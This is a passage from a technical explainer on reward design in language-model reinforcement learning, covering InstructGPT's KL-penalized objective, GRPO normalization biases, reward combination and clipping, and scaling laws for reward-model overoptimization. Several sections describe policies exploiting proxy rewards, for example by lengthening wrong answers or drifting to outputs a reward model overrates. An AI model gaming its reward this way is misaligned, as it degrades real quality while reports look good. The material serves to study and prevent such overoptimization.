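$$E_{(x,y)\sim \pi^{\text{RL}}}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, E_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[ \log \pi^{\text{RL}}(x) \right]$$

The first average in the objective is over prompts and the current policy's (π<sup>RL</sup>) responses to them. It takes the reward model's score and subtracts a penalty, weighted by β = 0.02, that grows as the response becomes more likely under the current policy than under the starting model, π<sup>SFT</sup>, which was trained on demonstrations. The second average, weighted by γ = 27.8, is over text from GPT-3's original training data and rewards the policy for predicting that text.

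If a response scores 1.2 and has a log-probability ratio of 10, the penalty is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, which leaves a reward of 1.0. A log ratio of 10 means that the current policy is about 22,000 times as likely as the starting model to write this exact response. Over 100 tokens, that is an average factor of only about 1.1 per token.

### Centring and scaling

The pairwise loss determines only the differences between scores, so a reward model may score typical responses near 5 or near −5. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers therefore added a constant to the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. An exact baseline would cancel a constant offset, but PPO's baseline is predicted by a learned value function. If typical responses score 5 and the value function predicts 0, typical responses look 5 points better than average, and training reinforces whatever the policy samples. InstructGPT's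 value function started as a copy of the reward model and would have had the same offset, so centring probably mattered less there than for a value function trained from scratch.

Subtracting one constant from every score cannot remove offsets that differ between prompts. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) centred scores during reward model training, with a small penalty that pulls the average of the two scores in each comparison toward zero. GRPO needs neither method because it subtracts each group's mean.

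Scaling the reward changes its balance with the other terms. If every score in the InstructGPT objective were ten times larger and β stayed the same, the response in the example would get a total of 12 − 0.2 = 11.8, and the KL penalty would hardly matter. For the first average, this has the same effect as dividing β by ten, except that the gradient is also ten times larger. The larger gradient matters less than one might expect, because the Adam optimizer, which OpenAI used, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been. A KL coefficient copied from another project is therefore of little use unless the rewards have a similar scale.

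To compare reward models fairly, Razin and colleagues put their scores on the same scale. They sampled ten responses from the starting policy for each of 500 prompts, then used the mean and standard deviation of each reward model's 5,000 scores to normalize its scores throughout training. This makes the overall spread equal across reward models, but a model that separates responses well on one prompt and barely at all on another still does so after normalization.

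### The KL penalty, token by token

The reward model gives one score at the end of a response, but InstructGPT's training program applied the KL penalty at every token. The reward at token *t* of a response with *T* tokens is:

$$R_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

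The per-token log ratios add up to the log ratio of the whole response, so the total penalty is the same as in the objective, but each token now receives its own share. A token with a log ratio of 3 receives a penalty of 0.06 at the step where the policy chose it, so the training signal identifies which choices departed from the starting model.

The log ratio for a single response is negative when the current policy is less likely than the starting model to write that response, and the penalty then becomes a small bonus. The KL divergence, which is the average log ratio over the policy's own responses, is never negative.

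A coefficient of 0.02 allows very large changes. The policy that maximizes the first average in the objective multiplies each response's starting probability by *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup>, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With β = 0.02, if one response scores just 0.1 higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of *e*<sup>5</sup>, or about 150. Training normally ends long before the policy gets that far, so the number of updates also limits how far it moves. Even so, InstructGPT received its best human ratings with β at about 0.01 to 0.02.

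The penalty measures only distance, so it opposes a useful change as strongly as a harmful one of the same size. Moya and colleagues therefore list such regularization among the corrections that are not guaranteed to selectively reduce the errors a verifier accepts.

Developers can also add the KL penalty directly to the loss instead of the reward, as Nikulkov did with a coefficient of 0.001. The penalty then doesn't affect the advantages, which makes the value function easier to learn.

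### Mixing in ordinary text prediction

The second average in the InstructGPT objective addresses a side effect of reinforcement learning. In early experiments, the policies got worse at standard language tests. The table gives scores for 175-billion-parameter models tested without worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Reading comprehension (SQuADv2, F1) | French–English translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
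| GPT-3 | 64.3 | 38.9 |
| Demonstrations only | 57.7 | 36.9 |
| PPO without text prediction | 43.7 | 24.2 |
| PPO with text prediction | 59.9 | 34.3 |

For each minibatch, the training program calculated one gradient from the rewards and another from ordinary text, multiplied the text gradient by γ, and added the two. OpenAI's researchers used eight text examples for every response in reinforcement learning, which doubled the training time. With four examples per response, the policy's loss on ordinary text often rose throughout the run. In preliminary tests, using 32 led to better human ratings, but training took several times as long.

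A stronger KL penalty could not replace the text data. Ouyang and colleagues raised β as high as 2, a hundred times the default, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but the losses in performance on these tests remained and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the KL penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts, so it doesn't constrain how the policy handles a passage of French, for example, whereas the text data covers a much wider range of inputs.

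Mixing in text prediction also has drawbacks. Higher values of γ lowered the reward on validation prompts. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter policy given a standard question-and-answer prompt answered truthfully 54.6 percent of the time when trained without text prediction and 29.7 percent when trained with it, slightly below GPT-3 of the same size. Text prediction also did not always help, since the 6-billion-parameter policy scored about 47 on SQuADv2 with or without it.

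### Starting the value function from the reward model

When the KL penalty is part of the reward, the value function has to predict the final score minus the penalties on the remaining tokens. At the start of training, the policy and the starting model are identical, so those penalties are zero and a copy of the reward model has the right target. As the policy changes, the value function also has to learn the expected penalties, which a frozen copy can't do. Nikulkov therefore moved the penalty into the loss when he tested one network as both reward model and value function.

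Ordinary reward models introduce a larger error when they score unfinished responses. For a model based on Llama 3.1 8B, Nikulkov found that the scores at earlier tokens typically differed from the final score by about 3.7 points (a mean squared difference of 13.6). His method of training reward models on unfinished text reduced the gap to about 1.1 points. Some gap is unavoidable because the rest of the response can still turn out well or badly.

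In his PPO runs, the advantage at each token was the final score minus the value function's prediction just before that token. If the prediction is 3.7 points too high, the advantage is 3.7 points too low. But the prediction depends only on the text so far, so the error is the same whichever token the policy chooses next. Over many samples, the error adds noise without favouring one token over another. This may be why the value function's inaccuracy in the first 20 to 30 steps seemed to do no lasting harm.

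This protection depends on the setting λ, which was 1 in these runs. With a lower λ, the advantage depends less on the actual final score and more on the value function's predictions later in the response. This reduces noise if the predictions are good, but if they are poor, their errors no longer cancel out, and the policy can learn to prefer tokens only because they lead to text the value function overrates. A run with a lower λ might therefore gain more from starting with an accurate value function than Nikulkov's did.

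The frozen value function also kept the policy closer to its starting point, with 26 percent less KL divergence, while reward scores on validation prompts were similar. Nikulkov suspects that constant changes to an ordinary value function add noise to the policy's updates.

### Dividing by the group's spread

Written as a formula, GRPO's advantage for the *i*th of *G* responses to the same prompt is:

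$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here *r*<sub>i</sub> is the reward of that response, *r̄* is the average reward in the group, and *s* is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The division puts all prompts on the same scale, so a prompt with rewards between 0 and 100 does not overwhelm one with rewards between 0 and 1. It also discards information about how much the responses differ, as three groups of four show:

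| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.354 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 0.51, 0.50, 0.50, 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.007 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | none |

In the first group, one response is clearly the best and one is clearly the worst. The second group could come from four equally good responses and a grader whose scores vary by 0.01 between readings. Both groups produce the same advantages, so noise in the grader can cause as large an update as a real difference in quality. If GRPO only subtracted the mean, the second group's advantages would be fifty times smaller than the first's.

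Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this hardly changes the second group's advantages. A constant as large as 0.1 would reduce them to about 0.09 while leaving the first group's at 1.10. Rounding the scores to the nearest 0.1 would make all the scores in the second group equal. Choosing the constant or the rounding step requires an estimate of the grader's noise, which developers can get by scoring the same responses several times.

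The loss of information is greatest in groups of two. The better response always gets 1 and the worse one −1, so only the sign of the difference remains, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. The paper studies rewards that depend on the other responses in the group, such as a bonus for diversity. With this bonus, dividing by the standard deviation changed the predicted balance between two answers at the end of training by up to 0.19 in probability. In tests with groups of four and eight, trained 9-billion-parameter policies came within 0.01 of the predictions.

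The researchers also compared GRPO with and without the division on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions. The results were almost the same for groups of two (0.508 with the division and 0.491 without, where lower is better). For groups of four, they were slightly worse with the division (0.207 against 0.181). The researchers therefore left the division out of their other experiments. These differences are small and come from an unusual kind of reward, so they don't establish that the division generally harms training.

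### Easy and hard prompts

Dividing advantages by the standard deviation of a group's rewards changes how much each prompt counts, even when the rewards are accurate. Groups in which nearly all the answers are right, or nearly all are wrong, have a small standard deviation, so the division enlarges their advantages. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calls this a *difficulty bias*.

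Suppose seven of eight answers are correct. Subtracting the mean gives the wrong answer an advantage of −0.875, and dividing by the standard deviation changes this to −2.65. In a group split four to four, the division changes the advantages from ±0.5 to ±1. It therefore triples the advantages in the first group and doubles them in the second. Ignoring signs, the eight advantages then add up to 5.3 in the first group and 8 in the second, compared with 1.75 and 4 without the division. The division reduces the relative difference between the groups, but the evenly split group still has the larger total. The guide overstates the effect when it suggests that nearly unanimous groups end up with larger advantages overall.

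*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out the effect exactly for right-or-wrong rewards and very large groups. If *p* is the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly, GRPO without the division increases the average of *p* across prompts. With the division, it increases the average of:

$$2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}$$

The slope of this function is 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 2 at *p* = 0.5 and about 10 at *p* = 0.01. An extra percentage point of accuracy therefore counts about five times as much on a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time as on one that it solves half the time.

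Developers may want this emphasis on hard problems if they trust the reward source. But when all but one of the answers in a group get the same score, the one different score may be a mistake.

*Dr. GRPO*, short for "GRPO done right", omits the division. It also corrects a second bias, which comes from averaging each answer's loss over its tokens. Under ordinary GRPO, each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty it would receive in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, so the policy can reduce the penalty per token by making wrong answers longer. Dr. GRPO changes the averaging so that the penalty per token no longer depends on the answer's length.

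Omitting the division by the group's standard deviation also makes the updates smaller, which complicates comparisons between the two methods. According to calculations in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), when just one answer in a group is correct, the advantages shrink nearly threefold in a group of eight and up to about tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. When half the answers are correct, the advantages shrink by half at any group size. Adam compensates for much of the overall change, but a KL penalty in the loss becomes stronger relative to the reward. A comparison that keeps all other settings fixed may partly measure the effect of this relatively stronger penalty.

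### Groups with equal rewards

When all the rewards in a group are equal, the numerator and standard deviation in the advantage formula are both zero. The small constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero, so every advantage is zero.

As a policy improves, it answers more prompts correctly on every attempt. Fewer groups then contribute to each update, and the updates become noisier. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups that are entirely right or entirely wrong and samples more prompts until it has a full batch. This keeps the number of useful groups constant but requires extra sampling.

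Discarding groups also introduces a bias. A policy that solves a problem 10 percent of the time will fail all eight attempts in a group 43 percent of the time. Discarding those groups raises the average share of right answers in the remaining ones to about 17.6 percent. The group mean therefore overestimates the policy's success rate on average, and training penalizes wrong answers more than it should. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias but does not remove it.

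### Can rescaling fix low reward variance?

Razin and colleagues proved that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. Multiplying all the scores by a number *c* greater than 1 multiplies the reward variance by *c*², but the researchers warn that this may not help. When the variance is low, the true gradient is very small, so a gradient estimated from a few samples may be mostly noise, and multiplying the scores amplifies the noise along with the gradient. In their preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the overall pattern of results. They suggest that more sophisticated rescaling may still help, especially with more samples per prompt, and that reward models could be trained to leave wider gaps between scores.

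GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a stronger form of rescaling because the factor differs for every group. Whether it helps depends on why the gaps between rewards are small. For one experiment, Razin and colleagues built a reward model that ranked responses perfectly but had low reward variance, by multiplying the ground-truth reward by 0.001 for half of the prompts. They trained policies with RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others for the same prompt and does not divide by the standard deviation. Under GRPO, if the constant in the denominator was small enough, the factor of 0.001 would cancel and these prompts would get the same advantages as with the original reward.

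Razin and colleagues think their theory applies to GRPO as well as RLOO. But when a reward is accurate and its scale is too small, the formula suggests that GRPO would avoid most of the slowdown. They did not test this. Their GRPO runs repeated a different experiment, which combined public reward models with several starting policies to see whether the best reward model depends on the policy.

When the gaps between a trained reward model's scores are small, however, its errors may be as large as the real differences in quality. Division enlarges both equally, so the policy then takes full-sized steps in a largely wrong direction, whereas without the division it would hardly have moved. This drift is harder to notice on a training curve than a stall.

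### Adding several rewards

Most recent training runs combine rewards, usually as a weighted sum. Before any division, the advantage of the sum is the weighted sum of the separate advantages:

$$A_i = w_1 A_i^{(1)} + w_2 A_i^{(2)} + \dots$$

The influence of each reward therefore depends on its weight multiplied by how widely it varies within a group. Its average level is irrelevant. Consider four answers scored both by a correctness check and by a reward model for style, with equal weights:

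| Answer | Correct? | Style score | Sum | Advantage of the sum | Advantage after standardizing each reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −2 | −1 | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The weights are equal, but the style scores vary almost four times as much as the correctness scores, so training on the sum would reinforce answer C, which is wrong, more than any other. If the training program first divides each reward by its own standard deviation in the group, it reinforces answer B most. The same effect of scale probably explains why OpenAI's model learned the right refusal style only after the researchers multiplied their hand-set rule weights by ten.

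Standardizing every reward within each group again amplifies small differences, so a style score that varies by only 0.01 would count as much as correctness. Dividing each reward by a standard deviation measured once over many prompts avoids this, as Razin and colleagues did when comparing reward models.

Under GRPO, a reward with a tiny weight can still have a large effect. Suppose developers add a formatting bonus of between −0.01 and 0.01. The bonus hardly matters while some answers to a prompt are right and others wrong. But if all four sampled answers are correct, the rewards might be 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation then gives advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so the formatting bonus determines the whole update. This happens more often as the policy learns to answer more prompts correctly, and late in a run it may be learning mainly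 about formatting.

Combining reward models can also help when reward variance is low. Razin and colleagues suggest that when one model gives a policy's responses nearly the same score, another may separate them more clearly, which makes training less likely to stall. The summed reward then depends mostly on the model whose scores vary more, so that model also needs to be accurate.

### Clipping and reshaping rewards

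PPO's clipping limits how much a token's probability changes after the policy has sampled a batch. InstructGPT's training split each batch of 512 responses into eight minibatches of 64 and updated the policy on each in turn. Clipping could affect only the last seven updates, because before the first one the policy had not changed since it wrote the responses. Clipping doesn't check whether an advantage is correct, so it treats a large advantage caused by grader noise like any other.

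*Reward clipping* caps the score itself, which protects against outliers. For example, four responses might score 9, 1, 1.2 and 0.8, where the 9 is an error by the reward model. The mean is 3, so the misscored response has an advantage of 6 and the other three have advantages of about −2 each. With scores capped at 3, the advantages become 1.5, −0.5, −0.3 and −0.7. The error still pushes the policy in the wrong direction, but the misscored response's advantage is a quarter as large.

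GRPO's division already limits outliers, because no advantage in a group of *G* responses can exceed √(*G* − 1). Without a cap, the faulty response in this group would get an advantage of 1.73. But the ordinary responses would all get advantages between −0.63 and −0.52, so the policy would learn very little about which of them is better.

A cap can also stall training. If the policy improves until every response scores above a cap of 3, all the rewards are equal and the advantages vanish. Training then stops pushing the policy toward higher scores, but this also prevents real improvements that the reward model could still have measured.

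A smoother alternative is to pass the score through the sigmoid function, which keeps the order of the responses but compresses high and low scores. Raising a score from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03. The policy therefore gains more reward from improving a poor response than from raising a good one's score further into the range where reward models are often unreliable.

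Reshaping rewards before adding them can also change which response gets the higher total. For example, one response might score 6 for helpfulness and −2 for safety, while another scores 1.5 for both. The plain sums are 4 and 3, so the unsafe response ranks higher. With the sigmoid applied to each score, the sums are about 1.12 and 1.64, and the balanced response ranks higher because extra helpfulness can no longer make up for a failure in safety.

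GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, which can undo much of the effect of reshaping scores with a sigmoid. For scores of 3, 3.5, 3.5 and 4, the sigmoid reduces the gap between the best and worst response from 1 to 0.03. The division then produces advantages of about 1.2 for the best response and −1.6 for the worst, almost as large as without the sigmoid. Developers who want small gaps between high-scoring responses to produce small updates therefore need to leave out the division or use a fixed scale. Razin and colleagues note that earlier proposals for transforming and combining reward models did not account for the effects on policy-gradient training.

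## Deciding how far to optimize against a reward model

The reward keeps rising during overoptimization, so the training curve doesn't show when to stop. Human ratings of every checkpoint would show this, but they are expensive to collect. Researchers have instead tried to predict where output quality peaks, what moves the peak, and how much quality a developer loses by stopping too early or too late.

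### A reward model in place of the human

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurement of overoptimization. To avoid the cost of human labels, the researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" model, which supplied the ground-truth reward in place of people. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They set aside 10 percent of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

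They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the policy's weights alone. It draws *n* responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger *n* means more optimization. The KL divergence from the original policy follows from *n*:

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 1.8 for the best of 16 responses, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000.

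One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses, according to a 12-million-parameter proxy, was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Scores on single prompts are this erratic, and smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. The pothole's high gold score also illustrates that the gold model is itself a reward model, so the experiment can't capture any difference between its scores and what people want.

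### Two curves

Gao and colleagues describe the average gold score as a function of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, starting from zero for the unoptimized policy. The curves for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning are:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes how strongly further optimization reduces that gain. (This β is not the KL coefficient in InstructGPT's objective.) Both coefficients take different values for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

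The slope of the second curve is α − β − β log *d*, which reaches zero at

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

At that point the gold score is β times *d*. With invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when *d* = 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20. It falls back to zero at *d* = 12.2, a KL divergence of about 148. The last column of the table shows a better reward model, with β = 0.35.

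| *d* | KL divergence | Gold score, β = 0.4 | Gold score, β = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 | 1.51 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 | 2.13 |
| 6.4 | 41 | 1.65 | 2.24 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 | 2.18 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0.00 | 1.52 |

Cutting β by an eighth doubles the KL divergence at which the gold score peaks and raises that peak by a quarter. Enlarging the proxy reward model had this kind of effect in the reinforcement learning experiments, where β fell smoothly with model size and α stayed nearly constant. More training data also raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients changed less regularly with data than with model size.

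The formula also implies that the peak is broad. Whatever the values of α and β, a run that stops at half the ideal KL divergence still gets 95 percent of the possible gain, and one that stops at twice the ideal gets 92 percent. At about 7.4 times the ideal, the gain falls to zero. A fairly crude stopping rule can therefore work if it stops within a factor of two of the ideal.

### What moves the peak

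Proxy reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave no higher gold score than one pass, while a single pass over 8,000 did much better. Larger reward models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass this threshold, although Gao and colleagues mention that other experiments at OpenAI had suggested otherwise.

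They also suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size and data, and found weak evidence for this. More recent experiments in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) give a reason for caution. The experiments trained creative-writing policies with *online DPO*, in which the policy writes two responses, a judge model picks one, and the update makes that response more likely relative to the other. After 250 training steps, the judge agreed with the ground-truth model on 79.2 percent of test pairs. After 300 steps, it agreed on 82.3 percent but produced a worse policy.

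The effect of policy size is less clear. Gao and colleagues optimized policies of only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, against the same reward model. The larger policy started from a higher score and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies peaked sooner when the judge reasoned before giving its verdict. An 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, while two smaller policies were still near their best when the run ended at about step 460. The two findings may be compatible, because Raychev and colleagues measured training steps rather than KL divergence, and a policy that moves further with each step will peak at an earlier step even if the KL divergence at the peak is the same.

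Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the policy on a fixed set of comparisons, and the policy's own probabilities act as an implicit reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summarization, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Performance rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and loosely constrained runs often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The curve Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, as did a quadratic in *d*, the form they had used for best-of-n sampling. Larger policies overoptimized less, which is consistent with Gao's result because in DPO a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

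### Why noise alone cannot cause a fall

Any selection by an imperfect score favours outputs that the score happens to overrate. This effect is called *regressional Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the proxy score is the true score *X* plus independent noise *Z*, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Among outputs with proxy score *c*, the average true score is

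$$E[X \mid X + Z = c] = c \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise has half the variance of the true score, the fraction is two thirds. Outputs with a proxy score of 3 then have a true score of 2 on average, and those with a proxy score of 6 have a true score of 4. The true score rises by a third less than the proxy score, but more optimization still improves it. Gao and colleagues prove that the same holds approximately for noise with other distributions if it stays within narrow bounds.

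The measured gold scores did fall, so something else must have contributed. The noise might be distributed differently than assumed, but the researchers mainly blame *extremal Goodhart*. The policy moves to outputs unlike those in the training data, where the patterns the reward model learned no longer hold. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. The researchers attribute the shortfall in α to noise and β to these failures. If noise were the only problem, a developer would never need to stop optimizing to protect quality.

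### What a KL penalty does to the outcome

Gao and colleagues also trained policies with KL penalties of different strengths. At a given KL divergence, a penalized policy had a higher proxy score than an unpenalized one but no higher gold score. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, so it affected the gold score much as stopping early would. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, which they mostly left at the PPO defaults.

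Later results seem to disagree on how strong the KL penalty should be. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) found that a single reward model needed a KL coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, and this lowered performance significantly. Raychev and colleagues compared coefficients from 0.1 down to 0.002 in online DPO, and the weakest did best. The policy's peak Elo rating, as judged by the ground-truth model, rose from 357 to 1,122.

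These results are consistent with each other if a penalty works like early stopping. A strong penalty would stop the policy before its peak, while a weak one would let it continue past it, so the best coefficient would depend on how far the policy would have gone without a penalty. The sweep by Raychev and colleagues covered only about 260 steps, probably too few for the weakly penalized policies to start getting worse. A longer run could have favoured a stronger penalty.

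### How much optimization the data can support

Gao's curves have to be fitted again for each reward model, and they don't show how the peak depends on the number of comparisons behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, address that dependence. In their law, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

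where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the *KL budget*, the greatest KL divergence the developer allows.

The law comes from a simple model of selection. Imagine a large pool of possible responses whose true scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A share *p* of the pool suits any given prompt. A dataset of *M* comparisons involves at most 2*M* responses, of which about 2*pM* suit the prompt, and nobody has any information about the others. The best of *N* draws from a normal distribution lies at most about σ√(2 log *N*) above the average. The KL budget sets a second limit, because picking the best of *N* responses uses up nearly log *N* of it. Together these give an upper bound:

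$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The bound holds for any way of using the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a procedure that come within a constant factor of it. The procedure compares every pair in a small set of responses, which gives their full ranking.

To test the law, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average ground-truth score that best-of-n sampling reached at any *n*. A linear function of √(log *M*) explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in these peaks, and 95 to 96 percent when noise changed about a third of the labels. Growth in proportion to *M* or √*M* fitted far worse.

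The evidence for the square root itself is weaker. With the smallest proxy, log *M* fitted about as well as √(log *M*), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log *M*) only from 2.5 to 3.6, and over such a short range the two functions look almost alike. Tests on the two larger proxies with clean labels favoured the square root. The experiments used real prompts but synthetic labels, and nobody trained a policy. Instead, they optimized against the proxy in two ways: best-of-n sampling, and reweighting the sampled responses by their proxy scores, which is an idealized version of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

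According to this law, the gain grows very slowly with more data of the same kind. Doubling 50,000 comparisons raises log *M* from 10.8 to 11.5 and its square root by about 3 percent. The actual gain could grow somewhat faster, partly because only relevant comparisons count. If one response in a thousand suits a typical prompt (*p* = 0.001), log(*pM*) replaces log *M*, and the same doubling raises its square root by about 8 percent.

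### Two laws, two stopping rules

Gao's curve falls after its peak, while the newer law only levels off, partly because Aouad and colleagues fitted it to each proxy's best result, which leaves out any later decline. Their theory also assumes a proxy that uses the comparisons perfectly and gives an average score to any response it has no information about. Optimizing such a proxy too hard gains nothing but does no harm. A neural network instead extrapolates, and can give a very high score to a kind of response that never appeared in its training data.

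Using Gao's law as a stopping rule requires a pilot run. The developer trains past the likely peak, has people or a trusted evaluator score checkpoints at several distances, fits α and β, and stops later runs near a distance of *e*<sup>α/β − 1</sup>. This method uses real measurements of the policy, but it needs a source of ground truth, and the stopping distance applies only to that reward model and training method.

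The newer law sets a limit before training starts, with a KL budget of about log(*pM*). A smaller budget leaves possible gains unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. If every response suited every prompt (*p* = 1), *M* = 50,000 comparisons would support a KL divergence of about 11, and each doubling of the data would add 0.7. But nobody knows *p*, and with *p* = 0.01 the limit drops to about 6.

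A KL limit from best-of-n sampling also can't be applied directly to PPO. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement, since many changes to a policy increase its distance from the starting model without affecting the reward. The two methods looked much more alike when measured against the proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. A PPO run stopped at a KL divergence of 11 might therefore miss most of its potential improvement. The new law is more useful for deciding whether to buy more comparisons than for deciding when to stop, which is better judged from a pilot run.

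Without either, a developer can limit the number of training steps, as DeepSeek-AI did when it used its preference reward only in the last 400 steps of R1's training. In the creative-writing experiments, policies lost an average of 60 Elo points between their peak and the end of the run when the judge gave only a verdict, and 130 when it reasoned first. On the usual Elo scale, a loss of 130 points means the peak checkpoint would beat the final one about two times in three.

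These losses depend on a single ground-truth model, trained on Reddit votes. When Raychev and colleagues had a different judge compare the best outputs from the two kinds of run, it preferred those from the verdict-only runs in just 42 of 80 cases. The stories also lost variety despite their high ratings. At the peak of one verdict-only run, 94 percent of them opened with the same line.

### Ensembles of reward models

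Developers can try to make the reward harder to exploit instead of stopping sooner. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score (*worst-case optimization*), and the mean minus a multiple of the variance (*uncertainty-weighted optimization*).

Suppose the five models give one response scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give another response 1.5. The first response has the higher mean, 2 to 1.5, because of a single outlier. The second has the higher minimum score, 1.5 to 1. It also has the higher uncertainty-weighted score if the multiple is 0.5, 1.5 to 0, because the first response's variance of 4 takes 2 points off its mean.

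In these experiments a 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the ground truth, and some runs used training data in which a quarter of the labels were wrong. With best-of-n sampling up to *n* = 12,500, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization under either of the two cautious rules. Taking the mean still led to overoptimization when labels were noisy. Final scores were up to about 30 percent higher than with a single reward model when labels were clean and about 75 percent higher when they were noisy. Under PPO, the cautious rules alone reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it. That coefficient was a twentieth of what a single reward model had needed, and the penalty did not noticeably reduce performance.

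The five models shared a pretrained network, which limits how much they can differ. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained Google's T5 language model five times from scratch and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data but diverged on optimized outputs, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. For summaries and dialogue, two models from different runs picked a different best response out of 16 more than half the time. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds produced better policies than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, though both did better than a single model.

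Taking the lowest or median score only makes sense if the models' scores are on a common level. The pairwise loss doesn't ensure this, so Eisenstein and colleagues centred the scores during training with the same kind of penalty as Razin and colleagues.

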